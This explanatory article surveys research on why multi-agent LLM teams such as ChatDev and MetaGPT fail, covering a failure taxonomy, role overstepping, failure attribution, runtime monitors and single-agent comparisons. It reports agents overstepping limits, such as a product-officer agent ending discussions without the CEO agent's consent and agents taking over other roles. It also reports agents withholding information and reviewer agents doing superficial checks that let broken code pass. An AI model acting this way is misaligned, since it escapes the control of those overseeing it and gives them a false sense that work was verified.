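Here $p_o$ is the share of labels on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Correcting for chance matters because most types of failure are absent from most traces, so two annotators who marked almost nothing would still agree most of the time.

The annotators reached a high kappa of 0.88, but they had just spent about ten hours resolving their disagreements. On two systems not used to develop the taxonomy, human annotators reached 0.79.

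For the full collection, Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 model as the annotator. They gave it each trace, the definitions and a few labeled examples. Its kappa with the human experts was 0.77, compared with 0.58 without the examples. It matched 94% of the human labels, but by the kappa formula, about 74% would have matched by chance. It missed 23% of the failures the experts had marked, and 17% of the failures it reported were not marked by the experts.

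The model then labeled 1,642 traces from seven systems, at an average cost of about $1.80 per trace. MetaGPT produced 430 of the traces, ChatDev 330 and AG2 597.

### What goes wrong most often

The table uses the paper's third version. Earlier versions give different percentages.

| Group | Type of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps already completed | 15.7% |
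| | Not recognizing that the work is finished | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task | 11.8% |
| | Losing part of the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Coordination between agents | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
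| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

These figures add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all recorded failures, not of runs. They also depend on which systems and models the researchers included. For example, 200 of the traces came from CodeLlama 7B, a small model from 2023 that repeated steps in 196 of them.

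AG2's attempts at school math include some simple failures. One problem was to find how much John spent on three goats and two cows. The assistant correctly calculated $4,500, but then worked out how much money he had left and gave that amount, $5,500, as its answer. Another problem, about gift bows, left out how much ribbon Monica had. The assistant pointed this out, but the agent standing in for the user kept sending the same instruction to continue.

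MetaGPT's chess program is an example of poor verification. The printed code works out moves only for pawns and has a comment where the rules for the other pieces should go. The printed tests check that a knight, a bishop and other pieces can make a permitted move, but not that the program rejects a forbidden one, so a chess game that allows any move could pass.

Cemri and colleagues found that many agents assigned to review the work checked only whether the code compiled or still contained "TODO" comments, even when prompted to be thorough.

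### ChatDev repeats itself, MetaGPT checks too little

The researchers compared MetaGPT and ChatDev on a larger set of 100 programming tasks. With GPT-4o, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the design and coordination groups, which the researchers attribute to MetaGPT's standard operating procedures. But it had 1.56 times as many verification failures, which they attribute to ChatDev's separate review and testing phases.

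The paper also gives counts for two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and CodeLlama 7B. Each column below covers 100 runs, and one run can have several types of failure.

| Failures | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, Qwen | ChatDev, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating steps | 96 | 35 | 97 | 99 |
| Not recognizing completion | 94 | 3 | 97 | 76 |
| All design failures | 230 | 51 | 361 | 304 |
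| All coordination failures | 34 | 32 | 279 | 139 |
| All verification failures | 29 | 130 | 161 | 137 |
| Total | 293 | 213 | 801 | 580 |

In 94 runs with Qwen, ChatDev failed to recognize that its work was finished, compared with only three for MetaGPT. This fits their designs, because ChatDev's agents have to agree that a conversation is over, while a MetaGPT role is mostly done once it has delivered its document. MetaGPT had more verification failures than ChatDev with Qwen but not with CodeLlama, so how these teams fail depends on the model as well as the framework.

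A system with fewer recorded failures may not produce better software. The o1 annotator produced all the labels for the 100-task comparison, and the researchers list no human check of whether those programs worked. On the original 30 tasks, where people did check, successful runs averaged about one recorded failure and unsuccessful runs about 1.3. However, the annotator marked four of MetaGPT's 12 successful runs as disobeying the task, but only three of its 18 unsuccessful ones.

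Cemri and colleagues suggest that not recognizing when a task is complete and withholding information are especially serious failures because they occur almost exclusively in unsuccessful runs. But in the ChatDev and MetaGPT data behind this claim, the first occurred in about four runs and the second in about two, which is too few to conclude that either is fatal.

AG2 does not belong in this ranking because the researchers tested it mostly on mathematics. Its starting score of about 85% on school word problems does not show whether it would build a better chess program than ChatDev.

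### When the product officer ends the meeting

Cemri and colleagues noticed that ChatDev's chief product officer agent sometimes ended the opening conversation without the CEO's consent and before the two had dealt with all the user's constraints. Later agents then built on an incomplete decision.

The researchers tried two fixes. First, they rewrote the role prompts so that only the more senior agent could end a discussion. They also told the tester to look for edge cases and avoid superficial checks. Second, they turned ChatDev's one-way chain into a loop that ended only when the CTO confirmed that the program satisfied every review, or when it reached a maximum number of rounds.

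They tried similar repairs on AG2's math team. One was a clearer prompt with a section on checking the answer. The other replaced the original two agents with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and allowed only the verifier to end the conversation.

| Version | ChatDev: 32 small programs | ChatDev: HumanEval | AG2 with GPT-4: math | AG2 with GPT-4o: math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 89.6% | 84.75% | 84.25% |
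| New prompts | 34.4% | 90.3% | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| New team structure | 40.6% | 91.5% | 85.50% | 88.83% |

New prompts increased the number of programs ChatDev completed successfully from eight to 11, raising its success rate by 9.4 percentage points. According to the paper's introduction, giving the CEO agent the final say contributed to this gain. The new testing instructions may have contributed too, since the researchers tested both changes together.

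The loop raised the number of working programs from eight to 13 out of 32. Even if it broke none of the original eight, that gain would fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance ($p = 0.06$). The researchers report no repeated runs for ChatDev and no cost for the extra rounds. On HumanEval, the loop added about three solved problems.

The AG2 results are more reliable because the researchers ran each version six times on 200 problems. The new prompt helped with both models, but the three-agent team helped only with GPT-4o, where it did no better than the prompt. The prompt also included an instruction on what to answer when a problem lacked necessary information, as in the ribbon example, so part of the gain may come from that one instruction.

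### Is the design to blame, or the model?

Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone will not fix these failures. They compare agent teams to human organizations, which can fail badly even when their members are capable. Their best evidence is that ChatDev improved when they changed its prompts and structure but kept the same model.

"Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?" also describes asking ChatDev for a Wordle game that picks a new five-letter word each day. ChatDev wrote a game with a fixed list of words. When told explicitly not to use a fixed list, it used one again and added new errors. The paper attributes this to how ChatDev interprets requests, but a model that followed instructions better might have solved the problem without any change to the team.

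The paper's counts for open models suggest that the model matters more than the framework, at least when the models differ greatly in ability. Replacing CodeLlama with Qwen removed 63% of the recorded failures in both ChatDev and MetaGPT, while replacing ChatDev with MetaGPT removed only 27% or 28%, depending on the model. This comparison is biased toward the model explanation because CodeLlama was so weak. But within MetaGPT, GPT-4o also had 39% fewer design failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though both were strong models at the time.

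The experiments therefore support only the claim that a better design can help when the model stays the same. They don't show that the failures would persist with much better models. Even with the design changes, ChatDev still failed on 19 of 32 small programs.

### Missing modules in ChatDev's error logs

ChatDev's own test records show a more basic kind of failure. Qian and colleagues sorted the errors that appeared when the system ran its programs with GPT-3.5:

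| Python error | What it means | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ModuleNotFoundError | Python cannot find a library or file that the program imports | 45.76% |
| NameError | The program uses a name that it has not defined | 15.25% |
| ImportError | Python cannot import the requested item | 15.25% |

These three account for about three-quarters of the errors. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 59 errors, so they may be quite imprecise. The remaining errors included badly initialized windows, incorrect method calls and missing files.

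Qian and colleagues conclude that the model tends to overlook basic elements such as import statements. Errors often persisted from one round of testing to the next, but once a program ran, later changes rarely broke it.

A missing module takes little teamwork to fix because its name appears in the error message. Many of the failures in MAST, such as a chess game that accepts illegal moves, produce no Python error and so don't appear in these logs.

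### Agents that take over each other's jobs

The CPO's early exit is a case of role overstepping, which *Mind Your Own Role* (2026) defines as an agent doing something within another role's written responsibilities.

Agents in these teams can overstep their assigned roles. *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in ChatDev on 500 programming tasks. An agent overstepped its role at least once in ten turns on 46.4% of the tasks with Qwen2.5 7B and on 43.4% with Llama 3.1 8B. Most of these cases were between the CEO and CPO agents.

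The count relies on the marker that ends a ChatDev conversation, so it partly measures whether that marker is formatted correctly. Including badly formatted markers raised Qwen's rate from 46.4% to 67.0%.

To get a measure that does not depend on the marker, Zhou and colleagues turned each agent's messages and each role description into embeddings. They calculated the similarity $s_{ij}$ between the messages of agent $i$ and the description of role $j$, and combined the results into a role clarity score:

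$$M = \text{softmax}(S) - I, \qquad C = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert M \rVert_F}$$

The softmax converts each agent's similarities into shares that add up to 1. Subtracting the identity matrix $I$ gives the differences between these shares and the ideal case, in which each agent matches only its own role. $\lVert M \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. A perfect match gives a score of 1. Two agents whose messages match both roles equally well would score exactly 0.5, and the untrained models scored 0.53 and 0.50. If the calculation covered only the CEO and the CPO, these scores would mean that the two agents' messages were barely distinguishable by role.

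The researchers then fine-tuned the models behind both agents on conversations in which the agents had kept to their roles. Overstepping fell to 8.4% with Qwen and 0.2% with Llama. The clarity scores rose to about 0.91 and 0.85, but the training rewarded clarity directly. Without that reward, overstepping still fell to 10.6% and zero while clarity hardly changed, so most of the drop in overstepping came from the example conversations.

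The software improved much less than the overstepping rate did. On ChatDev's SRDD requests, Qwen's overstepping rate fell from 81% to 16%, but its quality score rose only from 0.677 to 0.691, and slightly fewer of its programs ran. Llama's quality score rose from 0.617 to 0.676. These scores are averages of the three automatic measures from ChatDev's test, though Zhou and colleagues call them task success rates.

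Overstepping may also be mainly a problem for small models. In the MAST data, the o1 annotator found agents disobeying their roles in 45 of ChatDev's 100 runs with CodeLlama 7B, but in only four with the 32B version of Qwen.

Agents can also keep to their roles and still get the program wrong. When Basu and colleagues had Designer and Programmer agents build a Fibonacci game, only a pair of DeepSeek-R1 agents reached the correct solution and kept it. The LLaMA 3.2 and Qwen3 pairs kept closely to their roles but drifted from the solution.

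### Which agent made the mistake?

Developers need to know where a run went wrong before they can repair a team. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 agent teams, to test whether language models can find this out. AG2's tools generated most of the teams automatically, and the other runs came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents. The tasks were practical questions that often required web searches.

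For each run, the dataset names one decisive error. Let $Z(R) = 1$ if run $R$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $R^{(i,t)}$ be the same run with the action of agent $i$ at step $t$ corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The action is a decisive error if:

$$Z(R) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(R^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts. The definition is precise, but to apply it, annotators have to guess what would have happened if the error had been corrected. Three experts spent 84 hours in total on the annotations, about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers.

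Language models did much worse. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% for naming the step responsible, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

The step that caused a failure is hard to identify. In one Magentic-One run, a developer could reasonably blame any of three steps for the team's wrong answer. The team had to find the character missing from a short program in an obscure programming language. At step 8, the web-search agent returned incomplete definitions. At step 9, the coordinator passed them on without checking them. At step 12, another agent made up a solution from them.

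Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose step 12 in *DCFA*. Their method lists suspicious steps, maps how each depends on earlier ones, and uses a model to estimate how much correcting each step would help. It estimated that correcting step 8 or 9 would have reduced the problem without fully solving it.

Newer methods and models have raised accuracy considerably, but long runs remain difficult:

| Method | Correct step, generated teams | Correct step, Magentic-One |
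|---|---|---|
| Original Who&When methods (2025) | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| DCFA, average of six models (2026) | 44.8% | 20.7% |
| Adaptive influence graphs, Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 55.2% | 29.3% |

The generated teams' runs average about nine steps, and the Magentic-One runs average about 52. The last row comes from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), whose method named the correct agent in 71.2% and 63.8% of these runs, respectively. That method was not given the correct answer to the original question, but DCFA was, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

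Even these scores may be misleading. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that they depend on where the labeled step tends to fall. If most decisive errors came at step 2, for example, a program that always answered "step 2" would score well without reading anything. The paper therefore reports how much a method improves on such a guess. It also cites studies arguing that labeling a single step often makes no sense, because several errors can together cause a failure.

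A larger dataset, Who&When Pro, removes some of the guesswork about what caused a failure. Its creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept only those that then failed, according to *ReCast* (2026). The dataset has 12,326 runs from 15 frameworks, each with a known cause of failure. *BLADE* (2026) uses some of its MetaGPT runs. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tests only on 1,750 multi-agent runs, leaving out the single-agent ones because methods already trace nearly all of those failures correctly. This suggests that dividing work between agents makes mistakes harder to trace, although inserted errors may differ from the ones agents make on their own.

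### Replacing an agent that fails

A team might also recover from a failure during a run, before anyone has worked out the cause. *MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) adds a monitor to each agent that checks its output against the needs of its role and of the other agents, and sends back feedback if the output falls short. If the agent keeps failing or does not respond in time, a separate agent creates a replacement with a refined role description, and the rest of the team continues without starting over.

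The researchers tested this by deliberately causing faults in agents that all ran on GPT-4.1 mini. They shut agents down at random, or replaced, deleted and shuffled words in the agents' prompts or outputs. The table shows MetaGPT's success rate on programs with graphical interfaces.

| Fault | MetaGPT | MetaGPT with MA-Mesh |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | Not reported |
| Agents shut down | 7.4% | 66.9% |
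| Damaged prompts | 21.6% | 56.9% |
| Damaged outputs | 22.6% | 59.1% |

MetaGPT was the only system that completed none of the programs when all three faults occurred at once. Its roles work in a fixed sequence, so losing one can stop all the work that follows.

Most of these faults are artificial. Agents in ordinary use rarely receive prompts with shuffled words, and a few lines of code could restart an agent that has crashed. Lee and colleagues do not include such a restart among their baselines, so some of the gain may not require their monitors.

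The test without added faults is more relevant to the failures in MAST. On web programs, a team that MA-Mesh itself designed succeeded 59.7% of the time with the monitors and 46.1% without them. The monitors accounted for $0.055 of the $0.17 API cost per task, or about a third.

The quality of the monitors also mattered. When the researchers gave only the monitors a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, success on the graphical programs with damaged outputs rose from 67.9% to 85.8%. The method assumes that the monitors and the agent that creates replacements never break down.

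## Could one agent do the same work?

If every role in a team runs on the same model, one agent can usually take on the roles in turn and get similar results, often at lower cost. Teams still have some advantages on long programming tasks, but a single agent can gain some of these with a better prompt or a fresh start.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (January 2026) argues that a single agent could do the work of a homogeneous workflow, in which all the agents use one model and differ only in their prompts, tools and positions. ChatDev is an example, and so is MetaGPT unless a developer assigns different models to its roles. In place of such a team, one agent could follow the Product Manager's prompt, then the Architect's, then the Engineer's, in a single conversation.

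### Why the results should match

Let $b$ be the shared model, $p_i$ the prompt for role $i$, and $h_{t-1}$ the record of everything written before step $t$. If role $i$ acts at step $t$, the model draws its message $m_t$ from a set of probabilities that depends only on these three things:

$$m_t \sim b(\cdot \mid p_i, h_{t-1})$$

The paper's main proposition is that one agent will produce any given transcript with the same probability as the team, under three conditions:

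1. Tools return the same result whenever they get the same input. A live web search might not.
2. The choice of the next role depends only on the visible record and the tool results, and not, for example, on one agent's private notes.
3. The model picks its words by a fixed rule, or both systems use the same random numbers.

The proof goes step by step. Both systems start with only the user's request, so they choose the same first role and send the same text to the same model. The possible replies and their probabilities are therefore the same. The same reasoning applies to each later step, provided the two records match up to that point.

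The third condition is stricter than necessary. If the probabilities match at every step, the probabilities of whole transcripts match too, even when each system uses its own random numbers. Shared random numbers are needed only if the two transcripts must be identical word for word.

### What the cache saves

The argument that one agent is cheaper depends on caching. For every token it reads, a language model computes sets of numbers called keys and values, which it uses when writing later tokens. A server can store them in a KV cache, so when the conversation continues, the model has to process only the new text.

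Let $L_t$ be the length of the text visible at step $t$, $\Delta L_t$ the part added since the previous step, and $g_t$ the cost of writing the reply. The paper compares the costs as follows:

$$C_{\text{team}} \propto \sum_{t=1}^{T} (L_t + g_t), \qquad C_{\text{single}} \propto \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\Delta L_t + g_t)$$

Suppose a request is 1,000 tokens long, four roles each write 1,000 tokens, and every role reads everything before it. Without a cache, the team processes 10,000 tokens of input (1,000 + 2,000 + 3,000 + 4,000). A single agent with a cache processes 4,000.

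The formula assumes that separate agents never share a cache. But a server can reuse its cache across calls that begin with the same text, so a team could save money in the same way by putting the shared record first and the role prompt last.

### An exact copy or a cheaper one

The proof and the saving depend on different ways of running the single agent. In the proof, the agent replaces its system prompt at every step, so the model receives exactly the input that the team's next member would have received. But the system prompt comes first, and each token's stored keys and values depend on all the text before it, so changing the prompt makes the cache for the rest of the conversation unusable.

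The program the researchers ran adds each role prompt to the end of the conversation instead. This keeps the cache valid, but it also leaves the prompts of all earlier roles in the model's context. An agent acting as the QA Engineer, for instance, would still have the Engineer's instructions.

The mismatch is greater when a team filters what each role reads. ChatDev's reviewer doesn't see the conversation in which the CTO and the programmer wrote the code, but a single agent playing the reviewer would. This could help it understand the code, or make it more likely to accept the programmer's mistakes. To copy the team exactly, the single agent would have to hide that conversation by starting a new prompt for each role. It would then make the same separate calls as the team, and the two would differ only in name.

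Filtering also weakens the argument that a single agent would cost less, because the formula treats cached text as free. In the earlier example of five MetaGPT roles that each write 2,000 tokens, the team reads 14,000 tokens of documents. A single agent with the whole history in its context would read 20,000, of which 8,000 are new and 12,000 cached. If the provider charged half price for cached tokens, the reading would cost the same in both cases.

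The paper suggests summarizing old messages when a conversation gets too long, and says the proposition still holds as long as the same roles act at the same points. But a summary changes what the model reads, so the probabilities match only if the team reads the same summary.

### AFlow's workflows with one agent

The experiments tested the cheaper version, using workflows that AFlow, which designs workflows automatically, had produced for GPT-4o mini. Each workflow ran three times as a team and three times as a single agent.

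| Test | Plain model | AFlow as a team | AFlow as one agent | Cost, team | Cost, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 89.1 | 90.1 | 91.1 | $0.198 | $0.198 |
| MBPP (code) | 72.6 | 78.8 | 78.8 | $0.393 | $0.283 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 87.0 | 93.6 | 92.9 | $1.134 | $0.697 |
| MATH (competition math) | 51.3 | 55.6 | 53.8 | $2.343 | $2.039 |
| HotpotQA (questions on several texts) | 71.1 | 72.1 | 68.4 | $1.438 | $0.530 |
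| DROP (questions on one text) | 66.2 | 83.1 | 81.1 | $0.771 | $0.345 |

On the two coding tests, the single agent did as well as the team. HumanEval is weak evidence because the plain model already scored 89.1 and the test set had only 131 problems. The team solved about one more problem than the plain model, and the single agent solved about one more than the team. MBPP is more informative because AFlow's workflow raised the score there by six points. The single agent achieved the full gain too.

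The paper concludes that one agent matches or slightly exceeds the team, but with AFlow's workflows the single agent scored lower on the four other tests. On HotpotQA it fell 3.7 points behind the team and did worse than the plain model. Repeated runs differed by only a few tenths of a point, so this was probably not chance. One possible reason is that many workflows collect several answers and choose among them. In a single conversation, the agent can copy its first answer in later ones, so choosing adds little.

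The costs are also less certain than they appear in the table. The researchers could not control OpenAI's cache, so they estimated an ideal cost by counting each message in the final conversation once. The HotpotQA cost of $0.53 doesn't match the paper's token counts, which would give about $0.98 at GPT-4o mini's standard prices. Those prices reproduce most of the other figures.

The researchers measured a real cache with the open model Qwen-3 8B and found that it saved almost no time. A HumanEval problem took 53.5 seconds with one agent and 55.0 with the team. The single agent scored higher, at 90.5% against 86.8%, but it read 42% more input because the history kept growing. The extra input confirms that the single agent and the team weren't reading the same text.

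### OneFlow and shorter procedures

The same paper introduces OneFlow, which designs workflows for one agent to carry out. It looks for a workflow $W$ that scores well on a task $T$ without costing too much:

$$W^* = \arg\max_W \left[\alpha P(W, T) - \beta C(W, T)\right]$$

Here $P$ is performance, $C$ is cost, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each matters. OneFlow starts with a single plain call. In each of 20 rounds, one model proposes a change to a promising workflow, and a second model revises the proposal to make it cheaper. OneFlow then tests the result on a fifth of the data. The workflows it finds tend to have fewer roles with longer prompts.

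On HumanEval, OneFlow's workflow scored 91.6 at a cost of $0.026 when a team of agents ran it, and 92.1 at $0.020 when one agent did. AFlow's longer workflow cost about $0.20 whether a team or one agent ran it. Shortening the workflow therefore cut the team's cost by 87%. OneFlow's workflows lost no accuracy on any of the six tests when one agent ran them, perhaps because a shorter workflow leaves less old text in the conversation.

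### One agent against four kinds of team

A larger set of tests suggests that the answer depends heavily on the task. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) summarizes a Google Research study of 180 combinations of model, task and team design. The latest version of the study adds two software tests, bringing the total to 260 combinations, so older figures from it don't cover software engineering.

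The researchers compared a single agent with four designs:

- **Independent:** three agents work alone, and the system joins their answers without comparing them.
- **Centralized:** a coordinator directs three agents and combines their work.
- **Decentralized:** three agents debate for three rounds.
- **Hybrid:** a coordinator directs the agents, who can also message each other.

All the designs had the same tools and similar computing budgets. The percentages in brackets are changes relative to the single agent's score.

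| Task | One agent | Best team reported | Worst team reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralized, 63.1% (+81%) | Independent (+57%) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralized, 66.4% (+6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralized, 34.7% (+9%) | Independent (−35%) |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70%) |
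| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2%) | Independent, 44.4% (−15%) |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+2%) | Centralized, 27.8% (−19%) |

Teams did well at financial analysis because the work divides naturally. One agent can read news and regulations while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. But when crafting an item in Minecraft, each step depends on the last. A single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, placed the stone and made the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three separate agents, although only the crafting was needed.

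A software procedure such as MetaGPT's is closer to the crafting task, since the design depends on the requirements and the code depends on the design. But none of the four teams used such a procedure, so the study doesn't test it directly. Each combination also covered only 20 software tasks, which leaves a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

The study's best-known conclusion is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. This fits the bug-fixing results, but the statistical evidence is weaker than the study implies. In its statistical model, the term for this effect is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for correlation between results on the same task ($p = 0.105$). The researchers cite a result as robust ($p = 0.004$), but it belongs to a different term, which shows only that scores tend to be higher where a single agent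 already does well.

The formula picked the best design in 87% of the held-out combinations from the original data. But for three newer models doing web research, it wrongly predicted each time that the hybrid team would win.

### Have better models closed the gap?

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, tested nine agent frameworks, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, on 15 datasets. They argue that teams lose their advantage as models improve. On HumanEval with Gemini 2.0 Flash, MetaGPT scored 93.2% and a single agent 90.2%, a gap of about five problems. The older scores they cite for comparison are 87.7% for MetaGPT and 67.0% for a single agent. (They print the gap as 10.7 points, but it is 20.7.)

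This overstates how much the gap has closed, because the 67% is the weak GPT-4 baseline from the MetaGPT paper. A fairer figure is about 81%. Against that figure, MetaGPT's lead with GPT-4 was under seven points, or under five if its score was the 85.9% that Hong and colleagues report. Its advantage on HumanEval may therefore have been small from the start. As in Gao and colleagues' MetaGPT result, the lead shrank in two other comparisons, from 16 points to 1.2 on MBPP and from eight points to 0.8 on GSM8K.

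The teams' extra token use did not shrink in the same way. On HumanEval, teams read about five times as many tokens as a single agent and wrote 3.5 times as many. On AIME, a difficult math competition, they read 220 times as many. AIME was the main exception to the trend, since teams kept beating single agents there.

On about 80% of the examples, both systems succeeded or both failed. Gao and colleagues offer three explanations, based partly on reading individual cases:

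- **The hardest step limits both systems.** If the model can't work out a key algorithm, giving other agents the easier steps doesn't help.
- **Too much input can overwhelm an agent.** In one coding team, the analyst and the tester raised so many unnecessary special cases that the coder failed the task.
- **Information gets lost between agents.** In a math debate, one agent found the correct answer, 55. The summary for the next round left it out, and the same agent then answered 28.

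The last two explain how a team can fail where a single agent succeeds. Gao and colleagues therefore suggest combining single agents with teams, for example by trying a single agent first and sending only difficult requests to a team. They report that this kind of combination raised accuracy by 1.1% to 12%.

### Two calls against five roles

Teams may work less well with small models than with large ones. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, Prajapati and Mohite (2026) tested a sequence of five roles on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters that can run on a home computer. One role clarified the request, and the others planned, solved, checked and judged. They compared this sequence with calling the model twice, using the second call to check the first answer.

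| Method | GSM8K | HumanEval | Tokens per problem (GSM8K / HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 75.0% | 96.3% | 295 / 466 |
| Five roles, structured messages | 45.0% | 56.0% | 8,688 / 9,726 |
| Five roles, plain text | 82.0% | 81.7% | 3,098 / 3,881 |
| Two calls, with a forced rewrite on code | 86.2% | 66.5% | 416 / 1,260 |
| Two calls, the second only if the code looks incomplete | Not tested | 95.1% | – / 453 |

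The structured messages used JSON, a format with labeled fields, and the model often got the format wrong. Switching to plain text raised the math score by 37 points, although the structured version ran on fewer problems. The model's context was also limited to 4,096 tokens, so long messages may have pushed out part of the original question. Either way, MetaGPT's structured outputs would be risky with a model this small.

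The title overstates the second call's contribution. On GSM8K, the first call alone scored 85.4%, higher than the five-role team. The second call corrected five of the 500 answers and made one correct answer wrong. Most of the improvement over the 75% baseline must have come from the first call, probably because it used a different prompt.

On HumanEval, the second call fixed four programs and broke 51. Its prompt required the model to write out the final function again, and the model introduced bugs into working code. When Prajapati and Mohite removed that requirement but still checked every program, the second call fixed two and broke none. A badly worded check can therefore do more harm than no check, whichever agent runs it.

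These results come from one model and two sets of short problems, so they don't show how the five roles would do on a large project or with a current frontier model.

### What separate agents can still offer

A team might still do better because each agent can start with a fresh context, several can work at once, they can use different models, and one can check another's work independently. Direct evidence from software work with 2026 models supports fresh contexts and extra checking, but one agent can get much of the benefit of both. Parallel work has produced small gains at a high cost. The tests of mixed models used older models, and the clearest results came from tests that did not involve software.

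*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment. It used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build whole programs and libraries from specifications. In one setup, a single agent worked alone. In the other, the main agent could decide how to divide the work and give parts of it to subagents, each with its own conversation. The subagents had no fixed job titles or procedure, so the experiment tests separate agents rather than a simulated company.

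On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the hidden-test pass rate by only about one to five percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost of a single agent. When Lyu and colleagues compared the two at equal cost, the single agent did as well or better. A smaller test with Claude Opus 5.5 on Claude Code showed similar patterns.

#### A fresh context

A fresh context helped when the agents worked for a long time. Lyu and colleagues ran both setups on three hard tasks for up to 20 hours of agent time. As its conversation grew, the single agent kept making small changes to the same code with little improvement, a problem known as context rot.

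The researchers then handed the single agent's code to a series of new sessions, each starting with an empty conversation. On all three tasks and with both models, the new sessions improved the program faster at first than one continued session did. On one task, a program that displays the differences between files, the series also finished clearly ahead with the newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Separate contexts can therefore help, but a developer can get them by restarting one agent and letting it continue from the saved files.

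*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for questions that require several facts. It compared one agent with five team designs, giving each the same number of thinking tokens. The single agent matched or beat the teams with all three model families, except when it used its context too poorly. That exception supports MetaGPT's reason for filtering messages, but only for work long or cluttered enough to cause this problem.

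#### Parallel work

An agent in a single conversation can do only one thing at a time, so the simulation argument doesn't cover speed. This limit matters little for MetaGPT and ChatDev, whose roles mostly take turns. A team that works on parts of a large program in parallel could finish sooner, as long as the parts fit together.

Dividing the work also changed how the code was organized. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, teams wrote more files and shorter functions, which was closer to the structure of the original human-written programs. The team had a clear advantage on the file-comparison program, where the single agent had put nearly all its code in one file. Where the single agent had divided the code into modules itself, the gap was small or reversed. A written design that lists the files, like the one MetaGPT's Architect produces, might have the same benefit without parallel work.

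Parallel agents can do much worse if they don't know what the others are building. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, gave two agents separate requests that affected the same code. In complementary pairs, the agents had to agree on an interface, and could fail if, for example, one wrote a function that returned a list while the other's code expected a dictionary. In contradictory pairs, the obvious solution to each request broke the other, although a joint solution existed. The table shows how often the final code met both requests when the agents used Claude Opus 4.8.

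| Setup | Contradictory pairs | Complementary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| One agent that delegates each request to a subagent | 58% | 77% |
| Two agents working in parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |

Telling the agents about each other made no significant difference, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. They usually discussed the right topics, but sometimes they read messages too late or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. The delegating agent did much better because it had both requests from the start, which suggests that shared requirements matter more than conversation between agents.

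Mediratta and colleagues point out that a single agent isn't always an option. In a large company, thousands of developers may send requests to their own agents, and collecting all the requests in one place first would slow everyone down. Such a company needs separate agents even if a single one would write better code.

More agents also cost more. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) gave web projects to teams of one to 32 agents, with four software roles and all running on a Kimi K2 model. Token use per agent was lowest in teams of around eight, which they call the efficient range, but total use kept rising as teams grew. If doubling a team raises its total use by half, for example, use per agent falls by a quarter but the user pays more. This part of their study didn't measure whether larger teams built better software.

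#### Different models

The proof doesn't apply to a team that uses several models, because one model can't reproduce another's probabilities. The models in such a team might also share fewer blind spots. So far, the gains from simply mixing models have been small.

In a pilot test in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, AFlow designed teams that used both GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. On HumanEval, the mixed team scored 87.0, below AFlow's teams with either model alone (90.1 and 90.8). On MBPP, it scored 80.0, between the two single-model teams. It came first on competition math and HotpotQA, but by less than a point. The researchers still expect well-designed mixtures to be useful, for instance with a cheap model handling simple steps and a stronger one handling hard steps.

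In the Google study's web-research task, teams that combined strong and weak models under a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored about two points higher. Neither result shows what would happen if two equally strong 2026 models wrote and reviewed the same program.

#### Independent checking

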